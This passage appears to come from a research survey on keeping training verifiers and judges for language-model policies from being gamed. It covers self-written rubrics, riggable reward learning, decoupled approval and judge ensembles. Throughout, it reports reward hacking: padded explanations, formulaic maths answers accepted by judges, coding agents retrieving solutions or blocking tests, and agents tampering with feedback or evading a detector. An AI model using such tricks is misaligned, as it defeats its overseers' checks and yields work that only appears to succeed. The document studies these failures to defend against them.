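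The policy's scores on its own rubrics suggest that it had not made its criteria very easy. After training on those rubrics, its answers earned only 69% of the available marks on them for IFEval prompts and 75% for a harder benchmark. A policy that had learned to write trivial criteria would score close to 100%. Yu and colleagues attribute the benchmark gains to answers that follow the policy's own criteria more consistently. But training on reference rubrics raised this consistency almost as much, also to 69% and 75%, so consistency can't explain why one kind of reward would work better than the other.

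In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained useful rewards even though the policy both wrote the criteria and applied them. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent splits a task into subtasks and gives each one to a copy of itself. Before a copy starts work, the parent writes a weighted rubric for the subtask, and the rubric stays fixed. The same model then scores the copy's work against the rubric, and that score is the reward for the subtask, while the environment checks whether the whole task has succeeded.

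Lyu and colleagues trained the rubric-writing separately. They ran the same subtask several times and used a program or an outside judge to determine which attempts had really succeeded. For each pair of a successful attempt i and a failed attempt j, the rubric incurred a penalty of

max(0, δ − sᵢ + sⱼ),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are its scores for the two attempts and δ is the lead that a success should have. If δ were 0.2, a rubric that scored the success 0.8 and the failure 0.7 would incur a penalty of 0.1. One that gave both full marks would incur 0.2, so indiscriminate leniency brings no advantage.

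On TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game, the policy completed 74.8% of tasks with its own trained rubrics and 73.1% when Kimi, a frontier model, wrote and applied the rubrics instead. With three runs each and standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.1 points, the difference is suggestive at best. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of self-judging, because the policy had learned from verified outcomes and Kimi had not. Before that training, the policy completed 72.3% of tasks with its own rubrics, slightly below the 73.1% with Kimi's.

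The benefit of verified outcomes is clearer on TextWorld-Sync, a set of text games in which agents must coordinate. Untrained self-written rubrics gave a success rate of 51.1%, no better than the 51.9% that Lyu and colleagues got by using an outside judge's verdict to reward each subtask. Training the rubrics raised the success rate to 60.3% and took about 44,000 calls to the outside judge, compared with about 148,000 when the judge's verdicts were the rewards.

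### Why some self-judging policies collapse and others improve

Self-written judges can be very strict when nothing rewards leniency. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote judges for its own work as a customer-service and app-using agent, without access to correct answers. The judges then stayed fixed and decided only whether the agent should try again and which attempt it should submit. No training followed, so the model had no reward to gain from lenient judges. On airline tasks the judges passed 6% of cases, although the agent had succeeded in 66%. Across four sets of tasks, they wrongly passed between zero and ten attempts per set. The design encouraged strictness by letting any single judge veto an attempt, but the result suggests that the leniency in other studies comes largely from rewarding it.

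The studies differ in whether they reward the policy for writing an easy rubric. In Think-with-Rubrics, one reward reinforces both the rubric and the answer, so a policy that writes an easier criterion and meets it becomes more likely to write such criteria again. Lyu and colleagues used separate rewards. The rubric score for a subtask reinforces only the steps the copy took to solve it, and the rubric text is rewarded for ranking real successes above real failures. Both kinds of training change the same weights, so each can still affect the other, but no update directly rewards the policy for writing an easy rubric.

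External information about which attempts were right also seems to matter. When Lyu and colleagues added a reward for rubrics that spread their scores widely, which requires no labels, success on the crafting game fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. A wide spread doesn't show that a rubric is accurate, because one that ranked every attempt in reverse would have the same spread. The safeguards in Soft-SVeRL likewise depended partly on examples with known verdicts. Think-with-Rubrics is the exception, since its self-rewarded policy improved without reference rubrics. However, a separate model applied the criteria, and it was 93% accurate on held-out verdicts.

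Training length may also explain part of the difference. Yu and colleagues got their best results after about 90 steps, when the rubrics had already begun to deteriorate. Lyu and colleagues trained their policy for 250 updates on one benchmark and 400 on the other without collapse, although their updates are not equivalent to those in Soft-SVeRL. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear whether separate rewards, verified outcomes or an independent judge would be enough alone.

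## Fixing the verifier before the episode begins

Designers can prevent the policy from choosing its own verifier by choosing one before the policy acts. This works only if nothing the policy does can change that choice. If the policy knows the verifier, it can still look for answers that the verifier overrates, so the value of fixing the choice in advance also depends on how good the verifier is.

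### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what they should be rewarded for while they act. Its running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and treats the first answer as final. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", but only 1 if it is "doctor". If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child that maximises reward will ask the mother, and so choose its reward function instead of learning it.

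The child would still ask the mother if doing so lost it 1 point whichever career was right, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. It may also refuse to ask either parent. In a version where both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned to avoid them and go straight to the banker's money. It valued this at 4.9 because it had never settled which career was right, but under the correct reward it earned −0.1. A coding agent does the same when it skips the full test suite because running it would lower its score.

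To state the condition exactly, let h be everything that happens in an episode, π the agent's policy, and ξ its initial beliefs about its environment. A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h), so the average reward function after h is e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R. The process is unriggable if

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) e(h)

is the same for every π, at the start of the episode and from any later point in it. In words, nothing the agent does can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. In the example, the sum equals the banker's reward function if the child asks the mother and the doctor's if it asks the father, so the process is riggable.

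An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns reward functions to environments μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

The agent's actions affect the right-hand side only through what they reveal about μ. If the parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one uncovers the same fact.

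Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player whose colour depends on a coin toss. Before the toss, the player can arrange to be rewarded for its opponent's victory instead of its own. The process is unriggable because the chance that the reward is for a White victory stays at 50%, as does the chance that it is for a Black victory. But the player will still make the swap, since losing on purpose is easier than winning. A training set-up would have the same flaw if it drew coding tasks and essays equally often and let the policy swap their verifiers. After a swap, each verifier would be used as often as before, but the essay verifier would grade the code, so the code would never be tested.

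Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable process, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. Switching to the uninfluenceable process doesn't solve the chess problem, because an agent facing the same expected rewards behaves the same way. That process may also need reward functions that nobody would choose, such as 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

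Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions that point an agent to a reward function written in an envelope. If the function was written an hour ago, the agent cannot influence it. If someone will write it in an hour's time, it is highly riggable, because the agent could write it itself. If it is whatever someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent again cannot influence it, but the designers have to work out what that would have been. Pre-committing to a verifier before the episode begins corresponds to the first case.

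### Feedback on an action the policy did not take

Sometimes designers cannot put the verifier out of reach. An assistant that learns from its user's ratings, for example, can influence the user. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a training method for such cases. At each step:

1. The policy samples an action a and carries it out.
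2. It independently samples a second action k from the same distribution, without carrying it out.
3. A supervisor rates how good k would have been in the original situation.
4. Training makes k more or less likely according to that rating.

Suppose the policy can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. In ordinary training, tampering earns 10 and working earns 1, so the policy learns to tamper. Now suppose the ratings are decoupled and the policy tampers half the time. Tampering adds 10 points in half of all steps, regardless of which action the supervisor is rating. Working gets an average rating of 6 and tampering gets 5, so training favours working.

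The general proof follows the same reasoning. If the true rating is δ(s, k) in situation s and tampering adds c, the expected update is

E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k | s)].

The second term splits into two factors because a, which determines c, is independent of k. The last factor is always zero, since raising the probability of some actions must lower that of others. This leaves the update that honest ratings would have produced.

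Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled ratings in a 3D game where an agent collects apples and can corrupt its feedback by moving the blocks that store it. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent tampered in 78% of episodes and had an average true score of 1.0. An agent trained on ratings of its own actions tampered in 18% and scored 13.4, while one trained on decoupled ratings tampered in 6% and scored 13.7. An agent whose feedback could not be corrupted also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled agent seems to have had no incentive to tamper. Most of the improvement came from replacing long-run rewards with ratings of single actions. Adding a tampering detector to ordinary training failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in small steps that the detector missed.

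The proof requires tampering to shift every rating by the same amount. It doesn't cover an action that raises only its own rating, such as persuading the supervisor that that action is good. It also assumes accurate ratings. If the supervisor honestly overrates padded answers, decoupling passes the full error on to the policy. Accurate ratings may also be harder to get, because the supervisor has to judge the consequences of something that never happened. In the game, the ratings came from a network that had already learned from the true rewards.

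### What has to be fixed, and by when

For most language-model training, it is simpler to fix the verifier and give the policy no access to it. Several settings besides the choice of judge affect the score, so they need to be fixed too.

| Item | Deadline | What the policy could do if it stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and sampling settings | Before a block of training | Trigger a fallback to a weaker judge, for instance with an answer too long for the main one |
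| Prompt | Before a block of training | Choose a format that brings up a more lenient prompt |
| Rubric | Before the policy sees the task | Write or negotiate easier criteria |
| Aggregation rule | Before a block of training | Aim for the rule that best suits a split verdict |
| Number of attempts, and which one counts | Before the policy sees the task | Resubmit until one reading is generous |
| Tie-breaks and failed runs | Before a block of training | Cause a tie or a crash that counts as a pass |

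Leaving the policy even one choice can restore most of the advantage that the designers removed. Suppose they fix everything except the number of attempts, and the judge accepts a certain wrong answer on 20% of readings. If the policy can submit that answer five times and keep the best verdict, the chance of acceptance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the judge gives numerical scores with independent errors, keeping the highest of five scores helps the policy as much as choosing freely among five judges.

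Tie-breaks matter in a similar way. If two judges each independently accept a wrong answer 20% of the time, a rule that rejects ties lets through 4% of wrong answers, because both judges must accept, and a rule that accepts ties lets through 36%, because one acceptance is enough. If the policy can influence which rule applies, it can get most of the benefit of choosing its judge.

A selection rule fixed in advance can still let the policy influence which verifier it gets. If a fixed router chooses the verifier by reading the answer, the policy can affect that choice through what it writes. The rule should depend only on things the policy can't affect, such as the task's identity or a random number the policy has not seen.

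*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep building on their own code, shows how to protect a verifier program. The verifier rebuilds the software from the agent's source files and ignores any compiled version left behind. It runs the code under a restricted account that cannot write the reward file or read the expected outputs, and it stops the agent's processes before computing the reward. A failed build, a missing test case or a timeout gives a reward of zero, so the agent gains nothing by preventing tests from running.

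### How much a frozen judge protects

Chen and Pan compared two versions of the image generator Scale-RAE to measure the effect of freezing the judge. The reward was the generator's own estimate of how well a picture matched its prompt. In one version, the judge used the generator's current weights, and in the other it kept the original ones. They trained the same parts of the generator in both versions, with five runs each.

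Before training, Chen and Pan set aside pairs of good and bad pictures for the same prompts. The frozen judge's weights could not change, so it ranked the good picture higher with a probability of 0.812 throughout training. For the judge with shared weights, that probability fell to 0.630, where guessing would give 0.5.

Freezing the judge helped the pictures much less. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for, the generator lost 9.4 points with the shared judge and 7.6 with the frozen one, so freezing avoided only about a fifth of the loss. The pictures stayed varied and looked normal but matched their prompts less well. For example, a white truck became a van.

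The frozen judge also became less useful as the generator changed. Chen and Pan compared its scores with those of an external panel of three models trained on human preferences. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores fell from 0.76 to 0.18, where 1 means they put the pictures in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. A narrower range of quality among the later pictures could explain some of that fall. But GenEval scores fell too, so the judge was also missing real losses.

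Refreshing the judge helped less each time. In another experiment, with five rounds of 2,000 training steps, Chen and Pan updated the judge on the generator's latest pictures between rounds and then froze it again. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly after each refresh, but its peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds. The judge had labelled the new pictures itself, so the updates added no outside information about its mistakes.

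A verifier can also go out of date because the task changes. Arunkumar and colleagues, who trained policies to explain access-control decisions, tested a verifier with one current rule missing. It was wrong about 10.1% of the 124,416 possible requests without the most influential rule, and about 2.3% without the least influential. An audit that used the same outdated rules would miss all these errors. Without the most influential rule, the verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher in only 4.2% of comparisons. Rankings matter more than absolute scores in GRPO, so a verifier can be wrong about many decisions and still give a mostly useful training signal.

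### Which verifier to commit to

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured the selection error of a range of flawed verifiers, meaning the chance that a verifier prefers the worse explanation. They then trained policies against the verifiers and recorded the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with training on the exact reward. For the same selection error, verifiers that were too generous on average did 2.3 times as much damage as those that were too strict, though this figure rests on only four verifiers. In replication runs the ratio was 3.2, with too much uncertainty to settle its size. A plausible reason for the pattern is that a policy can learn to produce more of whatever a generous verifier wrongly rewards, while a strict verifier mostly withholds reward from good work.

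Results from a second generous verifier support this account. The verifier checked whether an explanation mentioned the relevant features but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The policy again learned to pad its explanations, and the verifier's score reached 0.974 while the true score was 0.692. Random errors may have different effects. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school mathematics in which random false rejections did more harm than random false acceptances.

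A verifier must be strict, and it must also distinguish between the answers in a group. One of the flawed verifiers checked only whether the policy had stated the right decision. Almost every answer soon passed, so 137 of 150 training steps gave no signal. The true score fell from 0.731 to 0.714, and the answers had little of the padding that the generous verifiers caused.

A general accuracy figure doesn't show which of a judge's errors a particular policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this before training. They studied 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answer that language-model judges sometimes accept as correct mathematics. For each one they calculated its exposure,

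exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of answers sampled per training step, p is how often the starting policy produces that kind of answer, and f is the judge's false-positive rate on it. Exposure is the number of times per step that the policy should initially expect a reward for the trick.

With 256 answers per step, a trick that the policy uses 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that the policy uses 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. The policy is therefore predicted to exploit the first trick earlier, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second.

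The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in 36 runs against seven judges. In 12 runs it came to exploit at least one trick, and the first trick it exploited always had the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone identified this trick in 6 of those 12 runs, and the policy's habits alone in 2. The policy never came to exploit a trick with an exposure below 1.92. In six further runs, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures, exposure predicted correctly every time.

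Static accuracy was a poor guide to which judge the policy would exploit. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% in only one of three. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept the tricks this policy tended to use. A designer choosing a judge should therefore sample answers from the policy about to be trained and check which bad ones the judge accepts. If the judge's prompt is changed to reduce false positives, for example by making the judge commit to its own answer first, this check should use the prompt that will be used in training.

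Task difficulty matters too, since the policy exploited the judges only on hard problems. If a judge accepts one of eight answers, that answer's advantage is +2.47, but if it accepts six, each accepted answer gets only +0.54. A successful trick therefore earns a much larger advantage on a problem the policy can rarely solve.

These results come from deliberately planted habits. The original policy produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 samples, so Lyu, Zhao and Qin fine-tuned it to produce them more often. Three control runs without planted habits showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The audit also covers only tricks someone has thought to test, and it is better at predicting the first trick to spread than later ones. Once a trick had spread, it was sometimes replaced by another with a higher false-positive rate, even one whose initial exposure had been low.

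Fixing one loophole did not protect the judge for long. In four runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one known trick, and each time the policy exploited another. Exposure had predicted the new trick in three of the four runs.

### The case for changing the verifier

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that any fixed reward function stops being effective as the policy becomes more capable, so the verifier must develop alongside it. The team trained coding agents to repair software, with a test suite as the verifier. They had already hidden later changes to the code and cut off network access where a task did not need it. Even so, agents retrieved existing solution material in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60.0% of all attempts.

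The team then added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalised suspicious ways of obtaining information. After each block of training, an AI reviewer inspected recent attempts, especially those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If it found a new recurring shortcut, the team added it to the monitor's list for the next block. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed by a monitored shortcut was 28.6% without the monitor and 0.6% with it. The share that passed without a monitored shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

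The evidence that the updates themselves mattered is weaker. The study compared a regularly updated monitor with no monitor, so a good monitor that never changed might have done as well. The monitor also determined what counted as a shortcut in the results, so a policy that had learned to evade it would have looked honest. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, as one would expect if some earlier passes had depended on shortcuts, but this drop can't show whether undetected shortcuts remained.

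Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, also argue for changing the criteria, but their system keeps the final test fixed. It improves an agent's harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model) without training the model. In each round, the system looks for recurring failures and turns them into criteria. A judge then checks the agent's behaviour against these criteria without knowing whether the task succeeded. The most informative criteria guide changes to the harness, but the system adopts a change only if it improves task scores on a separate validation set by more than a preset margin.

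On tasks not used in this process, the system scored 4.5 points higher than the best competing method with one model and 5.3 points higher with another. The system used the changing rubric to decide where to look for improvements and a fixed measure to check whether it had found one. This is a much safer use of a changing rubric than having it supply the reward.

### Changing it between episodes

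The two positions are compatible if the verifier stays fixed during each episode and changes only between episodes, by a rule the policy can't steer. The policy then can't choose its verifier during an episode, and the designers can still correct errors that training has exposed. Such a rule is hard to find because designers usually decide what to modify by looking at what the policy has done. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

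GRPO offers some protection, because it rewards each answer only for its own score. An answer gets no extra reward for leading the designers to adopt a more lenient judge later. But a policy can distort an update without being rewarded for it, by changing the data that the update uses.

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show how this can happen even when the policy is improving. Suppose a mathematics answer succeeds only if it has the right format and the right result, and a separate checker handles the format. The designers test the checker on recent answers by asking how often it scores a successful answer above a failed one, with ties counting as half. For a perfect format checker, this figure is

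1 − q/2,

where q is the share of failed answers that already have the right format. Early in training, with q at 0.16, the checker scores 0.92. Once the policy has mastered the format, q might be 0.96 and the score 0.52, close to guessing. The checker is still perfect, but nearly all the remaining failures are wrong results, which it was never meant to detect.

A learned format checker in their experiments behaved almost exactly like this. Its score on recent answers fell from 0.92 to 0.51, but it still ranked successful answers above badly formatted ones 99.5% of the time. A rule that replaced the checker whenever its score dropped would therefore have discarded a good checker.

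Such a rule can also select a worse replacement. Cieślak and Łubiński used comments labelled by emotion to compare a checker for one emotion with a version that mixed in information about another. The first detected its target emotion better, scoring 0.68 against 0.57. But judged by overall success, it scored 0.44 and the mixed version 0.68, so the audit would have chosen the worse checker. In a separate test on electrocardiogram data, retraining a checker on the policy's recent outputs and overall success made it worse at catching failures that the current policy no longer produced. Correct labels alone would not solve this, because a checker can't learn to recognise failures that are missing from its data. Keeping examples of the old failures in the training set prevented this decline.

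An update rule therefore needs information that doesn't come from the policy's recent behaviour. Designers can set the schedule in advance instead of waiting for a score to fall, and test each part of the verifier on stored examples of the failures it is meant to catch. They can also require a new version to pass that test before it replaces the old one. Recent outputs are still useful for finding new loopholes, but their labels should come from outside the loop. Chen and Pan kept the generator's own judge locked and scored just one output in 16 with their external panel. The generator's GenEval score rose from 49.5 to 54.4 with the panel's scores, but fell to 44.9 without them.

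The Qwen Team's monitor only partly meets these conditions, because the policy's behaviour determines which attempts the reviewer sees. However, as the team describes it, an update only adds patterns to penalise. A policy might hide a new shortcut to keep it off the list, but it could not use an update to make the monitor more lenient about an old one. Under such a rule, wrongly penalised behaviour may accumulate on the list. None of these studies isolated the effect of letting the policy influence the update rule, so the size of the benefit from preventing that influence is unknown.

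The loophole study gives a rough idea of how often to audit a judge. Tricks took hold after earning between 234 and 804 rewards. In the main runs, the first trick to take hold earned rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate implied by its initial exposure. At an initial exposure of 3 rewards per step, a trick would therefore take hold after roughly 30 to 220 steps. A policy could exploit a judge audited only at the start of a run of several hundred steps well before anyone checked it again.

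## Training against several judges at once

Even when the designers fix the judge in advance, the policy can learn that judge's errors. If several judges score every answer, a trick that works on only one of them earns less reward. How much less depends on the aggregation rule, the formula that combines their scores into one reward.

### Six aggregation rules

Suppose five judges score four answers to the same question from 0 to 10:

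- Answer A is correct and gets 7, 7, 6, 7 and 8.
- Answer B is wrong but fools three judges, and gets 10, 10, 10, 4 and 3.
- Answer C is wrong and fools all five, and gets 9, 9, 8, 9 and 9.
- Answer D is wrong and fools nobody, and gets 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3.

In the table, rᵢ is judge i's score, m is the mean of the five scores, and v is their variance, the average squared distance from m.

| Rule | Reward | A | B | C | D |
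|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | m | 7.0 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Median | the middle score | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Minimum | min rᵢ | 6 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the spread | m − λv, with λ = 0.5 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 8.7 | 3.8 |
| Unanimous acceptance | 1 if every rᵢ is at least 6, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dropping disputed answers | m, or the average of the undisputed answers if max rᵢ − min rᵢ exceeds 3 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 4.0 |

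GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Under the mean, B gets 7.4 against an average of 6.8, so training would make this wrong answer more likely. The median is worse here, because B gets the highest reward and the correct answer falls below the average. The minimum, the spread penalty and unanimous acceptance all discourage B. Dropping gives B the average reward, so its advantage is zero and it has no effect on the update. All six rules reward C.

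The mean works best when the judges make only random, independent errors. If those errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the merged score of five judges has a standard deviation of 4.5 points under the mean, 5.4 under the median and 6.7 under the minimum. The median can stay low when a trick fools two of the five judges, but a trick that fools three earns the full reward. Under the minimum, only one judge has to recognise each bad answer, but a single mistaken low score can cancel the reward for a good one.

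The spread penalty treats disagreement as a sign of error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from the same formula as the mean and the minimum. They ask how low the average score could go if some judges deserved more weight than others, with a price β on moving the weights away from equality. The answer is

−β log[(1/k) Σ exp(−rᵢ/β)].

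When β is very large, the weights stay fixed and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, so the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to m − v/(2β), which is the spread penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

B's scores form one high cluster and one low one, so they are not normally distributed. With β = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, the full formula gives B a reward of 4.3, while the variance penalty gives it 2.3, which is lower than any judge's score. Five scores are also too few to estimate the variance well, since even with normally distributed scores the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are harder to estimate than the variance.

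### The price of unanimity

Requiring every judge to accept an answer is the same as taking the minimum of their pass-or-fail verdicts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) calls this rule pessimistic voting when the verdicts come from one judge reading the same answer repeatedly. Suppose five judges make independent errors, and each accepts 20% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones. Under this rule, they accept only 0.03% of wrong answers, but also only 59% of correct ones.

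On hard problems, this loss can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a single judge will accept at least one correct answer in 78% of groups of 16, and the panel will do so in 62%. In most of the other groups, every answer fails.

A panel that must be unanimous can accept only answers that its strictest judge accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Any unanimous panel that included this model would reject at least as many correct answers.

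*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that detect false citations, measured this trade-off by applying three rules to the same lookups in three databases. Accepting a citation only if all three databases confirmed it caught 83.5% of false citations but also rejected 72.9% of genuine ones. A majority rule caught 41.7% and rejected 20.1%. Rejecting a citation only if all three databases lacked it caught 25.1% and rejected 4.9%. The first rule rejected so many genuine citations because the databases were incomplete, and a gap in any one of them was enough for rejection.

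A designer can choose a point between these extremes by setting the share of "reject" votes needed to fail an answer. *One-Sided Verification* recommends first limiting how many valid answers may be rejected, then catching as many wrong ones as possible within that limit.

Most of the rules need every judge's score, so five judges of similar size take five times as much compute as one. Unanimous acceptance can take less, because the system can stop at the first rejection. With the judges above, a wrong answer would need only 1.25 readings on average. Dropping answers also wastes the compute used to generate them.

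### Putting the judges on one scale

Taking the minimum score makes sense only if a 6 means much the same from every judge. If one judge scored every answer five points lower than the others, the minimum would almost always be that judge's score, and the other four would rarely affect the result.

Reward models can easily have this problem. Most of them learn from pairs of answers through the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer answer y₂ to answer y₁ for prompt x at

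σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, so each reward model can settle on a different zero point for each prompt. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, this makes medians and minimums meaningless. When they trained their own reward models, they added a small penalty on (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))², which pulls every pair of scores towards a common zero.

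Averaging the judges' scores is less fragile, because GRPO cancels out any constant difference in how strict they are. But a judge that uses the full range from 0 to 10 will still outweigh one that gives everything a 7 or an 8.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, convert each judge's score s to (s − μ)/τ, where μ is that judge's offset and τ its scale. They estimate both on answers set aside for this purpose. This corrects for a judge that is strict in general, but not for one that is strict about a particular prompt. Converting scores to ranks is not enough, because the gap between first and second place may be trivial for one judge and large for another. When a judge's scores are not evenly spaced, Afrin and Shihab recommend learning the conversion from examples with a common measure of quality.

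### The early reward-model studies

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a defence against over-optimisation in language models. The researchers reused Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train ensembles of five smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters. The five models in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. Because human raters often disagree, the researchers also ran a version in which they flipped 25% of the labels.

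The reward-model ensembles were first used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. Their gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The effect on individual answers was smaller than these figures suggest, as the ensemble's choice beat a single model's in about 58% of comparisons with noisy labels. Taking the mean of the models' scores still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

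In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. Training on the mean was therefore moving the policy towards answers that some models overrated and others did not. Using five reward models instead of four added little benefit. Picking the most accurate single model would not have been a reliable substitute, because validation loss did not predict which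 models would be over-optimised.

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch with five random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. When choosing the best of 16 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter models agreed 57% of the time if they shared the same pretraining and 40% of the time if they didn't.

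This extra diversity made the ensembles better. A larger reward model compared the best of 64 summaries with one from the starting policy. It preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time when a single 3-billion-parameter model had picked it, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining had, and 90.0% when an ensemble with five different pretraining runs had. Few developers could afford to pretrain five models for this, but developers can often get similar diversity by combining models from different companies.

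The choice of rule for combining scores mattered less. For the ensemble with different pretraining, the mean scored 90.0%, the mean minus the standard deviation 89.5%, the median 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%. With reward models of only 220 million parameters, the order partly reversed, and the minimum beat the mean by 72.7% to 72.1%. A cautious rule such as the minimum seems to help most when the individual judges are weak.

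In reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. But some habits became more common under every kind of reward. Assistants trained for helpfulness wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the source. Summaries rewarded for factual accuracy instead became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to fault. All five reward models in an ensemble scored these changes highly, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

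The two studies' results probably differ partly because they involve different kinds of error. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which tends to give each reward model different mistakes, and an ensemble is good at cancelling those. Human preference data contains consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, which every model trained on it can learn and exaggerate. The evaluator also matters, since a separate language model that had not seen the preference data detected more reward hacking in Eisenstein and colleagues' policies than their larger reward model did.

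Afrin and Shihab compared the rules again in 2026, with five reward models that each picked from 32 answers to school mathematics problems. On 120 test problems, the mean picked a correct answer 12 times, the minimum and the variance penalty 13 times, and the best single model 9 times. A difference of one problem is too small to favour any of the three ensemble rules, and the small policy solved only 3% of problems in a single attempt. The best single model inflated its scores clearly more than the ensemble mean did. Ensembles may therefore do more to reduce score inflation than to improve the answers.

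### Two language-model judges

Language-model judges usually come from different companies and read written instructions, so their errors may be more varied. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions, with judges rating each answer against a rubric. They evaluated the model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria, where it scored 0.257 before training.

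The policy scored 0.296 when trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as its only judge and 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. It scored 0.307 when the reward was the average of the two judges' ratings, so adding the weaker judge gave a worse result than using the better one alone. Liu and colleagues then dropped every answer on which the ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. This removed only about 5% of answers, and the score rose to 0.347.

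Liu and colleagues also tried using each judge's confidence. A language model assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 5, and these probabilities give an expected rating E and a variance V. The reward is the average of the expected ratings, with each judge weighted by 1/(1 + V). If one judge puts all its probability on 4 and another puts half on 1 and half on 5, their weights are 1 and 0.2, and the result is 3.8 instead of the plain average of 3.5. Gemini does not provide these probabilities, so they paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini. The policy trained with confidence weighting alone scored 0.330, lower than the policies trained with either judge alone. Adding the disagreement rule raised the score to 0.364, the best result in the study.

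GPT-4o-mini was one of the training judges in the winning pair and also did the final grading on HealthBench. Liu and colleagues did not use it to train the Gemini and DeepSeek policies. To check for bias, they had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, grade the same answers again.

| Training judges and rule | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0.296 | 0.285 |
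| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean with dropping | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights with dropping | 0.364 | 0.355 |

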